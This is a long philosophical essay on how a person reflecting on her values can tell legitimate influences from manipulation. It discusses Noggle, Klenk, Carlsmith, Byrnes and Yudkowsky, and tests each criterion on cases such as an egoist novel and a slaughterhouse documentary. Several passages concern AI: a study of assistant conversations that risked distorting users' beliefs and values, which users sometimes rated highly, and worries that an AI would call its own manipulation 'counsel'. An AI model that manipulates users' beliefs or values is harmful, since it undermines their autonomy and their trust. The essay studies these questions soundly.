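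Berker objects that the argument depends entirely on its second premise, which no brain scan supports. If we find that premise plausible, it is because we have thought about cases and relied on our moral intuitions. Someone who already accepts it doesn't need brain scans to conclude that pushing someone and pulling a switch are morally alike, and the scans give no one who rejects it a reason to reconsider. Berker adds that we would also have to check whether the thinking behind consequentialist judgments overlooks features that do matter.

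Greene (2014) replied in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* that although science can't produce a moral conclusion without a moral premise, the premise may be uncontroversial while the science is surprising. If research showed that juries in capital cases treat defendants differently because of their race, we would conclude that they were judging badly. That assumes race shouldn't matter, which hardly anyone would dispute, but we would have needed the research to know that race was making a difference. Similarly, experiments by Greene's group found that 31% of people approved of pushing the man, while 63% approved of using a distant switch to drop him through a trapdoor. Greene thinks that few people, on reflection, would want their verdict to depend on whether they used their muscles.

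He also offers an argument that doesn't require a list of irrelevant features. He compares quick moral reactions to a camera's automatic settings, which work well in the situations they were designed for. Evolution, culture and personal experience shape our reactions by trial and error, so it would be a "cognitive miracle" if they gave good results for problems that played no part in shaping them. For such problems, he says, we should rely less on quick reactions and more on slow, explicit reasoning.

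Greene seems right about the juries. The prosecution, the defence and almost everyone else accept his moral premise, so relying on it doesn't prejudge anything they disagree about. The footbridge case is less clear. A deontologist could say that pushing bothers her because it uses the man's body as a tool, and that physical force only makes this easier to notice. She would then have to explain why the trapdoor bothers people less, since it uses his body too, but needing to explain this doesn't show that she is biased.

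The argument from unfamiliar problems also assumes a measure of success, because trial and error improves a reaction only relative to one. If the measure is having children or staying popular, long experience doesn't make a reaction morally reliable, and a lack of experience may not make it any less so. Slow reasoning also has to start from some values, and an altruist and an egoist can start from different ones.

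Together, the two sides of this dispute suggest that we may exclude a response as biased if it depends on a feature that everyone involved already considers irrelevant, such as a defendant's race or a smell in the room. When people disagree about whether a feature is relevant, as they do about the difference between killing and letting die, calling the response biased only restates one side's opinion.

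### The sincere fanatic

In his 1996 paper, Noggle tried to avoid disputes about the ideal settings by asking whether objective ideals, the target's ideals or the influencer's ideals should count. Objective ideals might not exist, at least for emotions, since reasonable people disagree about whether something calls for anger or mere annoyance. If the target's ideals counted, an influencer who didn't know them couldn't tell whether he was manipulating her. Noggle therefore chose the influencer's ideals. On his view, a manipulator tries to move someone away from what *he himself* thinks is right for her to believe, want or feel. This makes manipulation resemble lying, since Noggle holds that a liar says what he himself believes to be false.

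Mills's account works the same way, because her manipulator knows that his reasons are bad. A proposal by the political theorist Keith Dowding does too, because it would forbid persuaders to appeal to reasons they don't accept or emotions they don't share.

This avoids the circle. An altruist and an egoist could both investigate whether Jones believed in God, perhaps by reading his letters, without settling anything about egoism. But it also implies that a sincere fanatic never manipulates anybody. Noggle accepted this, writing that a racist who stirs up racial fears may not be acting manipulatively if he honestly believes that his listeners ought to be afraid. The two captors with opposite doctrines would also not count as manipulative, provided that each believed what he taught.

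Werner supports the point with the example of a racist school principal who speaks to a student in an elaborately condescending voice. He wants her to feel fear and awe towards his own group because he thinks this is the proper state for someone like her. On Noggle's criterion, he probably isn't manipulating her. Nor is Egon, an extreme egotist who believes that other people's thoughts and feelings are ideal when they serve him, probably manipulating the people he influences. The criterion implies that the more self-centred a person's view of others is, the less he can manipulate them, which Werner reasonably thinks is backwards.

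The criterion also wrongly counts some people as manipulators. Suppose the principal, out of professional habit, for once treats the student with respect and tells her things that will help her. He still believes she would be better off ignorant, so he is moving her away from what he considers her ideal condition. Werner argues that this would count as manipulation on Noggle's view. Dowding's rule would similarly count a philosophy teacher as manipulative if she rejects egoism but presents the best case for it with some warmth, because she is appealing to reasons she doesn't accept.

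Even a thoughtful and sincere persuader can be a poor guide. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (2025) discusses someone who believes his thesis is true and rationally justifiable, and also knows of some accurate evidence or argument besides his own. Suppose he withholds it because he expects it to confuse his listener. By his own standards he is protecting her from an error, but she would probably still want to hear the evidence or argument.

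Noggle later suggested dividing the work. We could use the influencer's standard to decide whether someone is guilty of acting manipulatively, and an objective one for questions of public policy. A reflecting person's situation seems closer to the second. She isn't deciding whether to blame the racist. She is deciding whether to keep the fear he gave her, and his sincerity has little to do with that. (Michael Klenk's proposal, that a manipulator is someone careless about whether his methods reveal reasons, also makes the influencer's state of mind decisive.)

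Hanna's objective standard gives better results here. The racist manipulates his listeners if their fear is unwarranted, whatever he believes. Werner objects that on this standard a man could manipulate a friend by encouraging an attitude that both of them sincerely consider ideal, even after careful reflection. That is an odd use of "manipulate", but it needn't worry someone who only wants to exclude bad influences from her moral reflection. However, she can't always apply the standard. If the fear rests on invented crime figures, she can look up the real ones. If it rests on the belief that some people's lives count for less, she needs a moral view to reject it. Most of us have that view and are right to use it, but she can't use it when she is still trying to answer that moral question. She could still apply the influencer's standard, but it excludes the wrong arguments.

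### The novel, the speaker and the film

Under the influencer's standard, the altruist should find out what the novelist believed. She may trust the book's effect on her if he was a convinced egoist, but should disregard it if he thought egoism was nonsense and wrote for money. This seems a poor way to decide, since every word of the book could be the same in both cases. Under an objective standard, she needs to know whether the book makes her respond better or worse to her reasons, and so whether egoism is a mistake.

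She can more usefully test her reactions for consistency. A friend could rewrite the novel so that the altruists are brave and witty while the egoists whine. If the original draws her to egoism and the new version draws her to altruism, she is probably responding to how the characters are portrayed. As in the disease problem, this is a reason to distrust both reactions and doesn't favour either. An egoist might object that the original portrayal was accurate, because people who stop sacrificing themselves really do become wittier. He and the altruist could then look for evidence of whether this is true of actual egoists.

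Assisted dying can't be both murder and a right, so if the same people would believe the speaker on either day, he can persuade them of something false. They should set both conclusions aside, as they would in the disease problem, and compare the arguments. His sincerity would be a bad guide to which speech to exclude. If he privately thinks that assisted dying is a right, then on Noggle's earlier criterion Monday's speech is manipulative and Tuesday's may not be. A listener who therefore excluded only Monday's speech would let the speaker's private opinion settle the question for her.

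Listeners can also check each speech for false claims about medicine. But suppose he says on Monday that a doctor who gives a lethal injection kills her patient, while a doctor who turns off a ventilator only lets the patient die. A supporter of assisted dying may call this an appeal to omission bias, but an opponent will call it the most important point of the evening. Using the rule to exclude the argument would mean taking the supporter's side.

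The documentary's narration is accurate, but its viewers may still draw false conclusions. The experiment comparing audiences with and without the music could include factual questions, such as how long a pig usually remains conscious after stunning. If the people who heard the music gave worse answers, the butcher and the vegan should agree to discount any moral conclusions that depended on those errors. If both audiences knew the facts equally well and the music only made people sadder, the two would still disagree about how sad viewers should be. Barnhill similarly says that people who call a sad film manipulative think it makes viewers sadder than they should be, while its defenders usually think viewers feel the right amount of sadness.

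The butcher and the vegan might at least agree that a cello has no bearing on the ethics of killing pigs, so the rule about shared irrelevance seems to exclude the music. But an irrelevant cause can help someone respond to relevant things. Coffee has no bearing on whether a proof is valid, yet a mathematician shouldn't dismiss an error because coffee helped her spot it. The vegan thinks the cello works like the coffee, by making viewers more alert to what the pigs go through, while the butcher thinks it works more like wine, by clouding their judgment. The mathematician can check the proof to see whether the error is real. The butcher and the vegan have no comparable check, because how much the pigs matter is the very thing they disagree about.

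## Judging the method or the influencer instead of the argument

Several proposed criteria for manipulation are based on the method of influence, the person who uses it, or how far it moves people, rather than on the quality of the reasons. The butcher and the vegan can't check how much the pigs matter, but they could test whether the film's cello music would also help to sell bacon, or ask the director why she chose it. They could do either without judging how good the film's argument is.

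### Would the method work for any conclusion?

Bob, the orator who can convince you of anything, is suspicious because he would have succeeded whatever he was saying. Carlsmith turns this into a criterion, which he credits to discussion with the researcher Carl Shulman. If a process of persuasion would have worked whatever its content, that counts against its legitimacy. An altruist and an egoist could apply this criterion together, since they only have to check whether Bob can convert people both to altruism and to egoism.

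One difficulty is that ordinary attachments fail the test. As Carlsmith points out, people who love their hometown would have loved a different one if they had grown up there, and the same goes for families. If the criterion were applied strictly, a woman would have to set aside her loyalty to her sister, because she would have been just as loyal to some other sister. A utilitarian who counts everyone's interests equally might welcome this, but someone who thinks we owe more to our own families would not. So the criterion favors one side in disputes about partiality, though not in a dispute about assisted dying.

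The test also misses influences that work only because of their content. The egoist novel may be one, since it might not convert readers if its message were different. Another of Carlsmith's examples, also from Shulman, is a machine that produces bliss. People who regularly spend time in it come to see that time as the highest good, because the machine gives their brains a strong reward signal. Nobody could use it to persuade them that duty is the highest good, so it passes the test, though many people would call the result an addiction.

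The usual reason to distrust Bob is that what he persuades people of has little to do with what is true. Carlsmith notes that idealizing subjectivists can't give this reason, because on their view there is no independent truth about values. They could instead say that they want their values to depend on what they are considering and not on who is talking. Most people would probably agree until they were reminded that their values also depend partly on where they grew up.

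### A two-sided trial

An imaginary experiment shows what the criterion can and can't measure. Researchers recruit people who are undecided about legalizing assisted dying and randomly assign each one to hear a speech for or against it. They do this with two methods of persuasion and count how many listeners end up agreeing with the speech they heard.

| | Speech for | Speech against | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
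| Method A | 30% | 28% | 2 points |
| Method B | 30% | 6% | 24 points |

Method A works about equally well on either side. Even with 1,000 listeners for each speech, chance could easily produce a two-point gap. A listener persuaded by method A therefore learns very little from having been persuaded, because the opposite speech would have had nearly the same chance of persuading her. Method B passes the test because it mostly fails when used to argue against assisted dying.

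The 24-point gap could mean that the case for assisted dying is better. It could also mean that these listeners care more about personal choice than about the sanctity of life, and that method B works by connecting a conclusion to things people already care about. With an audience that had the opposite priorities, the result might be 6% for and 30% against. Method B would pass again, and would seem to support the opposite conclusion.

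Mixing the two audiences makes the problem worse. If a fraction *p* of the listeners belong to the first audience and the rest to the second, then the percentages that method B persuades are:

*Speech for: 6 + 24p*

*Speech against: 30 − 24p*

The gap is 48*p* − 24. It is 24 points when everyone belongs to the first audience and 12 when three quarters do. When the audiences are equal in size, each speech persuades 18% and the gap disappears, so method B looks even more suspect than method A. These results differ only because the mix of listeners changes, since the speeches are the same in every case.

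The researchers could report the two audiences separately, which would usefully show that method B responds to content in both. But one audience's response would favour assisted dying and the other's would oppose it. The researchers would need a view about choice and the sanctity of life to decide which response reflects the merits of the case.

Method A's result is also weaker evidence against the method than it seems, because a clear and fair explanation of each side of a finely balanced question might persuade 30% of people one way and 28% the other.

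A better idea is to test the methods on questions with checkable answers, such as which of two medicines works better. Suppose method B persuades 30% of listeners when a claim is true and 6% when it is false, while method A persuades 30% and 28%. Suppose also that a listener starts out thinking a claim is as likely to be true as false. If method B persuades her, she should raise her confidence to 30/(30 + 6), or about 83%. If method A persuades her, she should raise it only to 30/(30 + 28), or about 52%.

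These figures help with moral questions only if moral questions resemble the checkable ones. Method B may do badly with false claims about medicine because listeners know some medicine and notice when a claim conflicts with what they know. They may also notice when a moral claim conflicts with their other moral views, but those views could be mistaken too. A moral realist can hope that the resemblance holds, while a subjectivist may doubt that the question makes sense.

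Calibration is more useful for finding bad methods than for certifying good ones. If a method persuades people of false medical claims as easily as true ones, a supporter and an opponent of assisted dying both have reason to distrust its effect on their moral views, and they can see this without agreeing about assisted dying.

### Would the influence survive disclosure?

Another test is to tell people how an influence works and see whether it still affects their views. The hidden-influence criterion depends on whether a person knew about the influence at the time, whereas this test depends on what she thinks after finding out. Researchers could tell the documentary's viewers how many extra people gave up meat because of the music, and then ask them again about meat.

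Some influences still work, and still look manipulative, when the target knows about them. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, describes Zaire, an online marketer and expert on targeted advertising. As her 30th birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She had no plans to have children, knows exactly what the advertisers are doing and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision. In a case Klenk takes from Gorin, a man competes for a promotion with a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk. He doesn't hide that he wants her to relapse, and eventually she does.

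The colleague was already struggling not to drink, so she can call her relapse a failure by her own standards. Zaire's case is closer to moral reflection, because the advertisements may be changing what she wants from life. They may have worn her down or made her notice something she had avoided thinking about, and in either case her doubts persist after disclosure.

Good influences can fail the test if disclosure comes too early. In the Bible, the prophet Nathan tells King David about a rich man who stole a poor man's only lamb. David is furious and says the man deserves to die. Nathan then reveals that the story is about David, who has taken another man's wife and had her husband killed. By then, David has already condemned himself. If Nathan had explained his method at the start, David would probably have found some difference between the rich man's case and his own.

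We could avoid ruling out Nathan's case by requiring only that an influence survive disclosure afterwards. But thorough brainwashing would pass that test too. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a survey of attempts to define manipulation, Steven Byrnes (2026) says that we should ideally judge an interaction beforehand. That would rule out brainwashing, but it may also rule out Nathan's case.

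Perhaps people could agree in advance to a kind of influence without knowing the details, as they do when they hire a therapist. A reader of Byrnes's post suggested that consent can turn manipulation into guidance. Another replied that quite a few people who consent to coaching or therapy later feel manipulated.

Someone also has to write the disclosure, and the butcher and the vegan would describe the music's effect differently. Both might accept a notice that gives only the number of extra conversions. Viewers would then have to decide whether those conversions were mistakes, and many would probably do so based on what they now think about meat.

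### Does the influencer care about revealing reasons?

Noggle's earlier account did not count sincere fanatics as manipulative, because they believe what they teach. Klenk also judges the influencer, but by a different standard. On the definition in *(Online) Manipulation*, a person acts manipulatively if they aim to make someone do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregard whether that method reveals any reasons the other person may have to do so. A fanatic who would use any method that worked is therefore manipulative, even if he is sincere.

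The influencer may care about the other person's reasons and still meet this definition. A canteen manager who puts fruit at eye level may be sure that her customers have good reason to eat it, but she doesn't choose the position to show them that reason. Klenk says much the same about parents who steer small children. He thinks such manipulation is often permissible, since he uses the word to describe an influence without condemning it.

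Klenk first called this attitude carelessness and later indifference. He explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that "carelessness" made people think of lazy influencers, when many manipulators plan very carefully. They are indifferent only to whether their methods reveal reasons.

The definition can also cover systems that have no intentions. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024), Klenk discusses software that tries several versions of a website on visitors and automatically keeps whichever one sells most. The winning version may be a trick that nobody planned. If we judge it by its function instead of anybody's intention, it counts as manipulative, because the software selected it for its effect on sales and not for revealing reasons to visitors.

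An altruist and an egoist can often agree about whether an influencer was indifferent. Both could read the documentary director's emails to find out whether she chose the cello because it made viewers notice the pigs, or because test audiences who heard it gave up meat. But her reasons for choosing the cello don't determine whether the viewers should keep their new beliefs. Suppose a charity sends out whichever fundraising letter brings in the most money, and the winner happens to be a plain, accurate account of a famine. The letter gives its readers good reasons to donate, even though the charity was indifferent to whether it did.

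Klenk acknowledges that his definition covers manipulative action but not what it is to be manipulated, which is what a reflecting person needs to know.

Detecting indifference raises a further problem. Klenk suggests comparing the method someone used with the one they would have chosen to reveal reasons, and treating a large difference as a sign of manipulation. To apply this to the documentary, we would have to say what a slaughterhouse film that reveals reasons would look like, and the butcher and the vegan would disagree. Klenk accepts that he still needs to specify what revealing reasons involves. Until someone does, the comparison is circular when people disagree about what counts as a reason.

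A persuader can also sincerely care about revealing reasons but be wrong about what those reasons are. A commenter on Byrnes's post observes that it is hard to distinguish someone who patiently wants you to understand the truth from someone who patiently wants you to understand a conspiracy theory. Being either person may feel exactly the same.

### Does the influencer care about the conclusion?

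We might instead accept an influencer who has no preference about what the person ends up valuing. A librarian who fetches books on both sides of a question seems safer than a campaigner who chooses books to win a convert. Byrnes considers an AI that would give people relevant information, which might well change their goals, but would not select it to change those goals in a particular direction.

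Byrnes thinks this fits our intuitions about manipulation quite well. He rejects it because he doesn't think anyone can explain something new and difficult without caring whether the listener understands. A good teacher notices where a pupil is confused and looks for an example that will help. She tries to change the pupil's beliefs in a particular direction, which can also change what the pupil wants. Byrnes wants future AI systems to explain surprising truths about AI safety to people in this way, so he can't ask those systems to be indifferent to the result.

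As a compromise, a commenter proposed that the AI try to make people fully understand the evidence and arguments without trying to influence their final conclusion. This seems a sensible rule for teachers too, and it would allow the philosophy teacher to present egoism with some warmth. It works best where we can test understanding separately from agreement. For example, a pupil can explain the case for assisted dying and still reject it. But Denny could have passed an exam on what his $10,000 could do, and people still disagree about whether he *fully* understood it before he felt its weight. An altruist may say that anyone who stays unmoved hasn't understood other people's suffering, while the egoist thinks he understands it perfectly well.

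Another commenter suggested checking whether the outcome depends on the listener. If an AI wants everybody to love pink ponies, it will adapt its arguments to each person, but we can predict the result without knowing whom it is talking to. If it is giving honest advice, we need to know something about the person to predict what she will conclude. This is almost the reverse of the symmetry test, which holds the audience fixed and varies the conclusion. The commenter's test would flag a campaigner who can persuade anyone, but also a good mathematics teacher whose pupils all reach the same answer. The commenter concedes that intelligent people given good advice may sometimes converge. If there are moral truths, good moral arguments may make people converge too. Treating convergence on a moral view as suspicious assumes that people's values should differ.

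### How far do the person's values move?

A simple way to avoid manipulating people is to avoid changing their values. Byrnes reports that Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, proposed a version of this in 2024 as a stopgap. It would penalize an AI for any difference between a person's values and what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. Harms admitted that he had no formal way to distinguish good changes from bad ones, and that the penalty would discourage harmless activities such as discussing the history of philosophy.

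Byrnes argued that the plan was even worse than Harms realized, because plain facts can also change what people want. He made the same objection to penalizing an AI for the size of its impact, since both good advice and manipulation can have a large impact.

Harms replied in the comments that he was concerned only with terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake. An AI could still change his plans by telling him that a shop was closed, but it shouldn't change how much he cares about pigs by telling him "intense stories about the suffering of pigs." He also described taking a detour on his way home from work because an accident had closed the road. The detour didn't change his mind about what was worth wanting. Byrnes conceded that his objection might have been an overstatement and added a note to his post.

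Harms's reply works for closed shops and roads. It is harder to apply to the woman who thinks that causing needless suffering is wrong and has never given much thought to pigs. If a story about a pig stops her eating pork, a vegan will probably say she has found a better way to follow a value she already had, and a butcher will probably say she has acquired a new one. Carlsmith contrasts people with an imaginary robot, Clippy, whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" in one place in its software. We could check whether a conversation had changed that line. People have no such line, only a tangle of beliefs, habits and desires, so we can't measure how far someone's terminal values have moved without first interpreting what they were.

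The choice of baseline matters too. If the woman never hears the story, she will keep passing the smiling pig on the butcher's sign and eating roast pork with her family on Sundays. The test treats the effect of these influences on her as neutral. If a meat company's advertisements would have reached her anyway, their effect is also part of the baseline, and the test would penalize an AI that talked her out of it rather than the company.

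The altruist and the egoist might agree, at least in clear cases, on how much a book had changed someone's views, but a rule against large changes would also block the corrections they hope to reach through reflection. One could instead measure how far the person's views are from those of an idealized version of her, but that requires deciding how to idealize her.

### "Counsel" and "manipulation"

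Byrnes wanted a definition of manipulation precise enough to build into an AI's motives, but he found none in his survey. He suspects there may not be one. In his view, people imagine a person's will as a starting point with no causes behind it, and say that someone has manipulated her when her action traces back to another person's will. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, we trace your action back to Bob. But all our desires have causes outside us, and the better we understand those causes, the less sense this picture makes.

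One commenter objected that we can describe deception without any such picture of free will. A person has certain preferences, someone gives her false beliefs, and she acts on them in a way that serves the deceiver. That seems right, but this account doesn't help us judge the egoist novel, which contains no falsehoods.

Byrnes also thinks that whether we call an interaction "counsel" or "manipulation" depends partly on whether we approve of it. He mentions Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, which would have needed a different title if Carnegie had considered its techniques manipulative. Byrnes fears that an AI with a desire not to manipulate people would, like people, classify its own influence as helpful counsel.

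If he is right, an altruist who calls the novel manipulative is partly expressing her dislike of what it does to readers. But the word may also be partly descriptive. Calling a dandelion a weed expresses disapproval too, yet gardeners who disagree about whether it is one can agree that it spreads quickly. Similarly, people who disagree about the novel can agree that method A persuaded 28% of its listeners of the opposite view. They would still need to agree that this is a good reason to exclude something.

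The best argument that a precise notion exists came from John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, who commented on a draft. He argues that general intelligence probably works by breaking problems into smaller ones and passing them to different parts of the system. A part could often do its job more easily by making the other parts serve its subgoal. If the parts kept doing this, the system would be very bad at solving complicated problems. So any working general intelligence must contain some way for its parts to cooperate without manipulating one another, and Wentworth guesses that many different minds would arrive at the same solution. He admits that his argument doesn't show what the solution is.

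Byrnes replied that the parts of a human mind aren't that separate. Someone who needs to dry a wool sweater before going out may think of using the dryer's hottest setting, then realize it would ruin the sweater. Wanting to look nice stays at the back of his mind while he thinks about drying, so he doesn't solve the problem by ceasing to care how he looks. Someone in the thread pointed out that people do sometimes get so absorbed in a subgoal that they forget what it was for.

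Wentworth may well be right that such a solution exists, but it is less clear that it would help the altruist. When the sweater's owner gets carried away with drying it, we can say that something has gone wrong by looking to his larger goal, since he still wants to look nice. The altruist is trying to find out what her larger goals should be, so she can't yet use them to decide whether the novel has taken her over or corrected her.

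### What the tests exclude

The table applies each test to the three cases, on the assumption that we can find out what the influencers were thinking.

| | Egoist novel | Speaker on assisted dying | Slaughterhouse documentary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Works for any conclusion | Suspect if a matching altruist novel converts as many readers | Excluded | Music suspect, footage probably allowed |
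| Survives disclosure | Allowed if readers remain converted | Allowed for listeners who still agree after learning of his skill | Allowed for viewers who still agree after learning about the music |
| Influencer cares about revealing reasons | Depends on the novelist | Excluded if he would use any trick that worked | Depends on the director |
| Influencer isn't aiming at a conclusion | Excluded if written to convert | Both speeches excluded | Excluded if made to convert |
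| Terminal values stay near the baseline | Excluded | Excluded if a speech changes them | Excluded if it changes how much viewers care about pigs |

Like Noggle's earlier criterion, a rule against aiming at a conclusion could exclude the novel if one author wrote it but allow the identical book from an author with a different aim. An altruist who learns that the author was trying to lead her to a conclusion should read more warily, but she can do so without discarding everything the book made her think.

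The speaker may not care whether assisted dying is legal. He still fails Byrnes's version of the test, which concerns what an influence is designed to achieve and not how the influencer feels, because he aims at one conclusion on Monday and the opposite one on Tuesday. The symmetry test also excludes him, and for a better reason, since his listeners' agreement is almost no evidence about assisted dying. But that test gives them a reason to discount only the fact that he persuaded them, not his arguments.

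The symmetry test is most informative about the documentary, because it can separate the effect of the music and narration from that of the footage. A meat company could recut the film with the same footage, cheerful music and a narrator who praises the plant's efficiency. If the new version made viewers more comfortable with eating meat, the soundtrack and narration would mostly determine how viewers react, and both the butcher and the vegan should distrust the original's effect. If viewers were still horrified, the effect would depend on what the footage shows. The butcher could reply that most viewers have never seen an animal killed, and propose showing both films to slaughterhouse workers. If the workers were unmoved by both versions, the butcher would say that they are used to the sight and can judge it calmly, while the vegan would say that they have become callous.

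## Letting the reflecting person's own standards decide

The butcher and the vegan can't agree on whether the slaughterhouse workers are calm or callous, but if we want to know what a particular viewer should make of the documentary, we could let her decide which influences on her are legitimate. On this proposal, an influence is illegitimate for a person if she would reject it as a way of forming her views. Nobody has to give her a list of biases or a theory of reasons. A Catholic who wants to defer to the Church may do so, which Brandt's rule forbade, and her neighbour may ignore every authority.

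The criterion looks promising by the standard of opposed judges, because an altruist and an egoist could both ask the viewer whether she minds being moved by music and would record the same answer. But what she "would" reject could mean what she would reject as she is now, or only after becoming wiser, and the second reading requires someone to define "wiser". That leaves Carlsmith's three options for choosing a procedure: without reference to her attitudes, by her actual attitudes, or by her idealized ones.

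### A procedure for everyone

If one procedure were right for everybody, the reflecting person's opinion of it wouldn't matter. Carlsmith finds full information the most compelling candidate, because someone who had it would have nothing left to learn from the world. But he doubts that the fully informed person would still resemble the original one. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines. This being can only explain the appeal by comparing it to abstract jazz, and insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether this version of himself has found something precious or gone badly wrong.

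Information also doesn't settle how to reflect. Someone who balances intuitions against principles must decide how much a principle's simplicity counts in its favour. One suggestion, which Carlsmith credits to discussion with the philosopher Nick Beckstead, is to use whatever balance works in subjects such as physics, where we can check the results. Carlsmith asks why methods that find the truth in physics should govern a subject that, for a subjectivist, has no independent truth to find. A person could answer that she trusts these methods, which may be a good answer but appeals to her attitudes.

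### Her actual standards

Suppose, then, that we go by the standards she has now. These can still reveal mistakes, because people break their own standards without noticing. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, describes Bob, who thinks abortion is wrong. Bob considers his Christian upbringing an invalid influence on his moral views, but it still affects how he weighs the arguments without his knowing. He is therefore wrong about where his own standards lead. A supporter and an opponent of abortion could both try to find out whether this is happening to him without first agreeing about abortion.

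Carlsmith raises three problems for this approach. One is that a person's standards may conflict. A woman may believe that she should settle moral questions calmly, and also that nobody who can think calmly about cruelty has understood it. Telling her to use the method she prefers doesn't help, because her standards conflict over which method to use. People who disagree about voting systems would have the same problem if they were told to vote using the best one. Her choice might depend on something arbitrary, such as the weather or the last book she read.

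If her standards alone decide what counts, they also become immune to criticism. Some people would lock in their present beliefs and never hear another argument, and on this rule they would be making no mistake. Most of us criticize our methods of reflection, partly by looking at where they lead. Carlsmith describes someone who doubts her preferred way of reflecting because she learns it would make her give up a value she cherishes. That seems sensible, but the same reasoning allows the altruist to reject the egoist novel simply because it leads to egoism. Her standards can be corrected only if results can count against a method, and in that case her present moral views help to decide which methods pass.

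The last problem is explaining why standards about reflection should outrank a person's other values. Carlsmith's example is Harriet, who wants her co-worker to suffer but wishes she didn't. Idealizers usually side with the wish, but both are desires, and it isn't obvious why a desire about another desire should take priority. Most of us favour the wish here because we think sadism is bad. But a man who learned as a boy to despise the people across the river might feel sympathy for them and wish he didn't. A rule that always favoured such wishes would remove his sympathy.

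### Her idealized standards

We could try to avoid these problems by asking what she would reject if she were idealized. But there are many ways to idealize her, and if we let her idealized self choose among them, we already need to know which way of idealizing her to use, so the same question comes up again.

Any stopping point seems arbitrary. Carlsmith considers the proposal that what is valuable for him is whatever ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years, provided that another ten copies, given the same time, would endorse every step. He wonders why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years, or further copies to check the checkers. Someone making a practical decision can stop when more checking isn't worth the trouble. A subjectivist can't stop for that reason, because on her theory the procedure's result makes things valuable, and a longer procedure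 might have caught a mistake in it.

A procedure would end the regress if using it led a person to approve of it, but too many procedures meet this condition. Suppose Ruth grew up in a strict religious community and wonders whether it is wrong to marry outside her faith. She could reflect in any of four ways, and each would change what she thinks about reflection.

| Procedure | What Ruth believes afterwards |
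| --- | --- |
| Hear all true arguments | Nobody should trust a belief that hasn't faced every objection |
| Hear only what trusted elders approve | Outside arguments confuse people, and the elders were right to keep them from her |
| Reflect only when calm | Strong feelings mislead people, so calm was essential |
| Undergo conditioning | The treatment cured her of her doubts, and others should have it too |

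All four procedures are self-ratifying, including the conditioning, which is the one that the rule most needed to exclude.

We might also ask each future Ruth about the other procedures. Suppose the Ruth who heard every argument and the Ruth who reflected calmly approve of each other's procedures and reject the other two, and the Ruth who listened to the elders and the Ruth who underwent conditioning do the same. Each procedure then has two votes out of four. But this result depends on which procedures the list's author included. If we add a second kind of conditioning, and the Ruth it produces votes the same way as the second pair, who also approve of her procedure, then those three procedures get three votes each while the other two still get two.

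Requiring Ruth's approval in advance works better. Conditioning horrifies her, so she would rule it out. But she also believes that some books are too dangerous to open, so she would rule out hearing all true arguments too, leaving only consulting the elders and reflecting calmly. The rule protects her from brainwashing, but it also removes the procedure most likely to show her that the elders are wrong, if they are. Her cousin at university might keep the arguments and reject the elders. Under this rule, both women's present views limit what they can discover.

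Whether Ruth's veto is circular depends on her reasons for it. If she avoids certain books because she knows she reads carelessly when frightened, her reason has nothing to do with marriage. If she avoids them because they lead people to marry outside the faith, she has used her answer to the question to decide what may count as evidence about it.

### Approval before, during and after

Ruth could instead start a book and stop reading as soon as she objects to its effect on her. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay similarly proposed idealizing through a series of "little baby steps each of which ratifies the next". The person's current self has to trust only the first step.

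Small steps can add up, however. Suppose altruism is at 0 on a scale and egoism is at 100. A woman who accepts any step of five points or less could move from one end to the other in twenty steps without ever objecting, and a patient indoctrinator could plan those steps. The commenter expected the idea only to help with the most obvious problems, leaving hard questions about which idealizations are best. The commenter also thought that even the simplest steps depend on values.

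There is also evidence that approval at the time is a poor guide. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's AI assistant Claude, looking for ones that could distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users who had sent personal messages drafted by the AI later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The ratings don't show how many of the users who approved later felt such regret, and Sharma and colleagues allow that some people may want to defer.

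Their definition of distortion is a version of the proposal. They count a value judgment as distorted if it is inauthentic to the person's own values, which they think each person must discover for herself. They mostly measured the potential for distortion rather than distortion itself, because a conversation often doesn't reveal the user's values. So an altruist and an egoist could agree on this criterion but might not have enough information to apply it.

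Regret afterwards is a useful warning, but a lack of regret proves little. A user who regrets a message still has enough of her old standards to notice the difference, whereas conditioning may leave Ruth with none of hers. Combining the three times doesn't solve the problem. If an influence needs her approval before, during and after, she can still block discoveries by refusing approval beforehand. If approval at any one time is enough, conditioning passes because she approves of it afterwards. If approval at two of the three times is enough, conditioning passes as long as it is pleasant enough for her to approve of it during the treatment too.

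### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a well-known paper in AI safety, Yudkowsky (2004) tried to build a procedure out of people's own standards. He asked what a superintelligent AI should do if its programmers didn't want to impose their own morality on everyone. He proposed that it predict what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, and that it act where those wishes agree.

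In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he must stop Steve from hurting people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, the thought of the killing would horrify him. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of what he calls Fred's volition. Fred's own standards rule out the influence of his hatred, as Bob's rule out the influence of his upbringing.

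Yudkowsky states his exclusion rule in the phrase "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". The AI would first determine which of a person's desires that person wants it to take into account, and only then what the person would want. Arbital's later *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* extends this to arguments, using conditions we would endorse to distinguish valid arguments from those that merely change our minds, such as a rotating pattern of pixels that hacks the brain. The theory gives no further criterion for manipulation, so it leaves open whose endorsement counts, and when.

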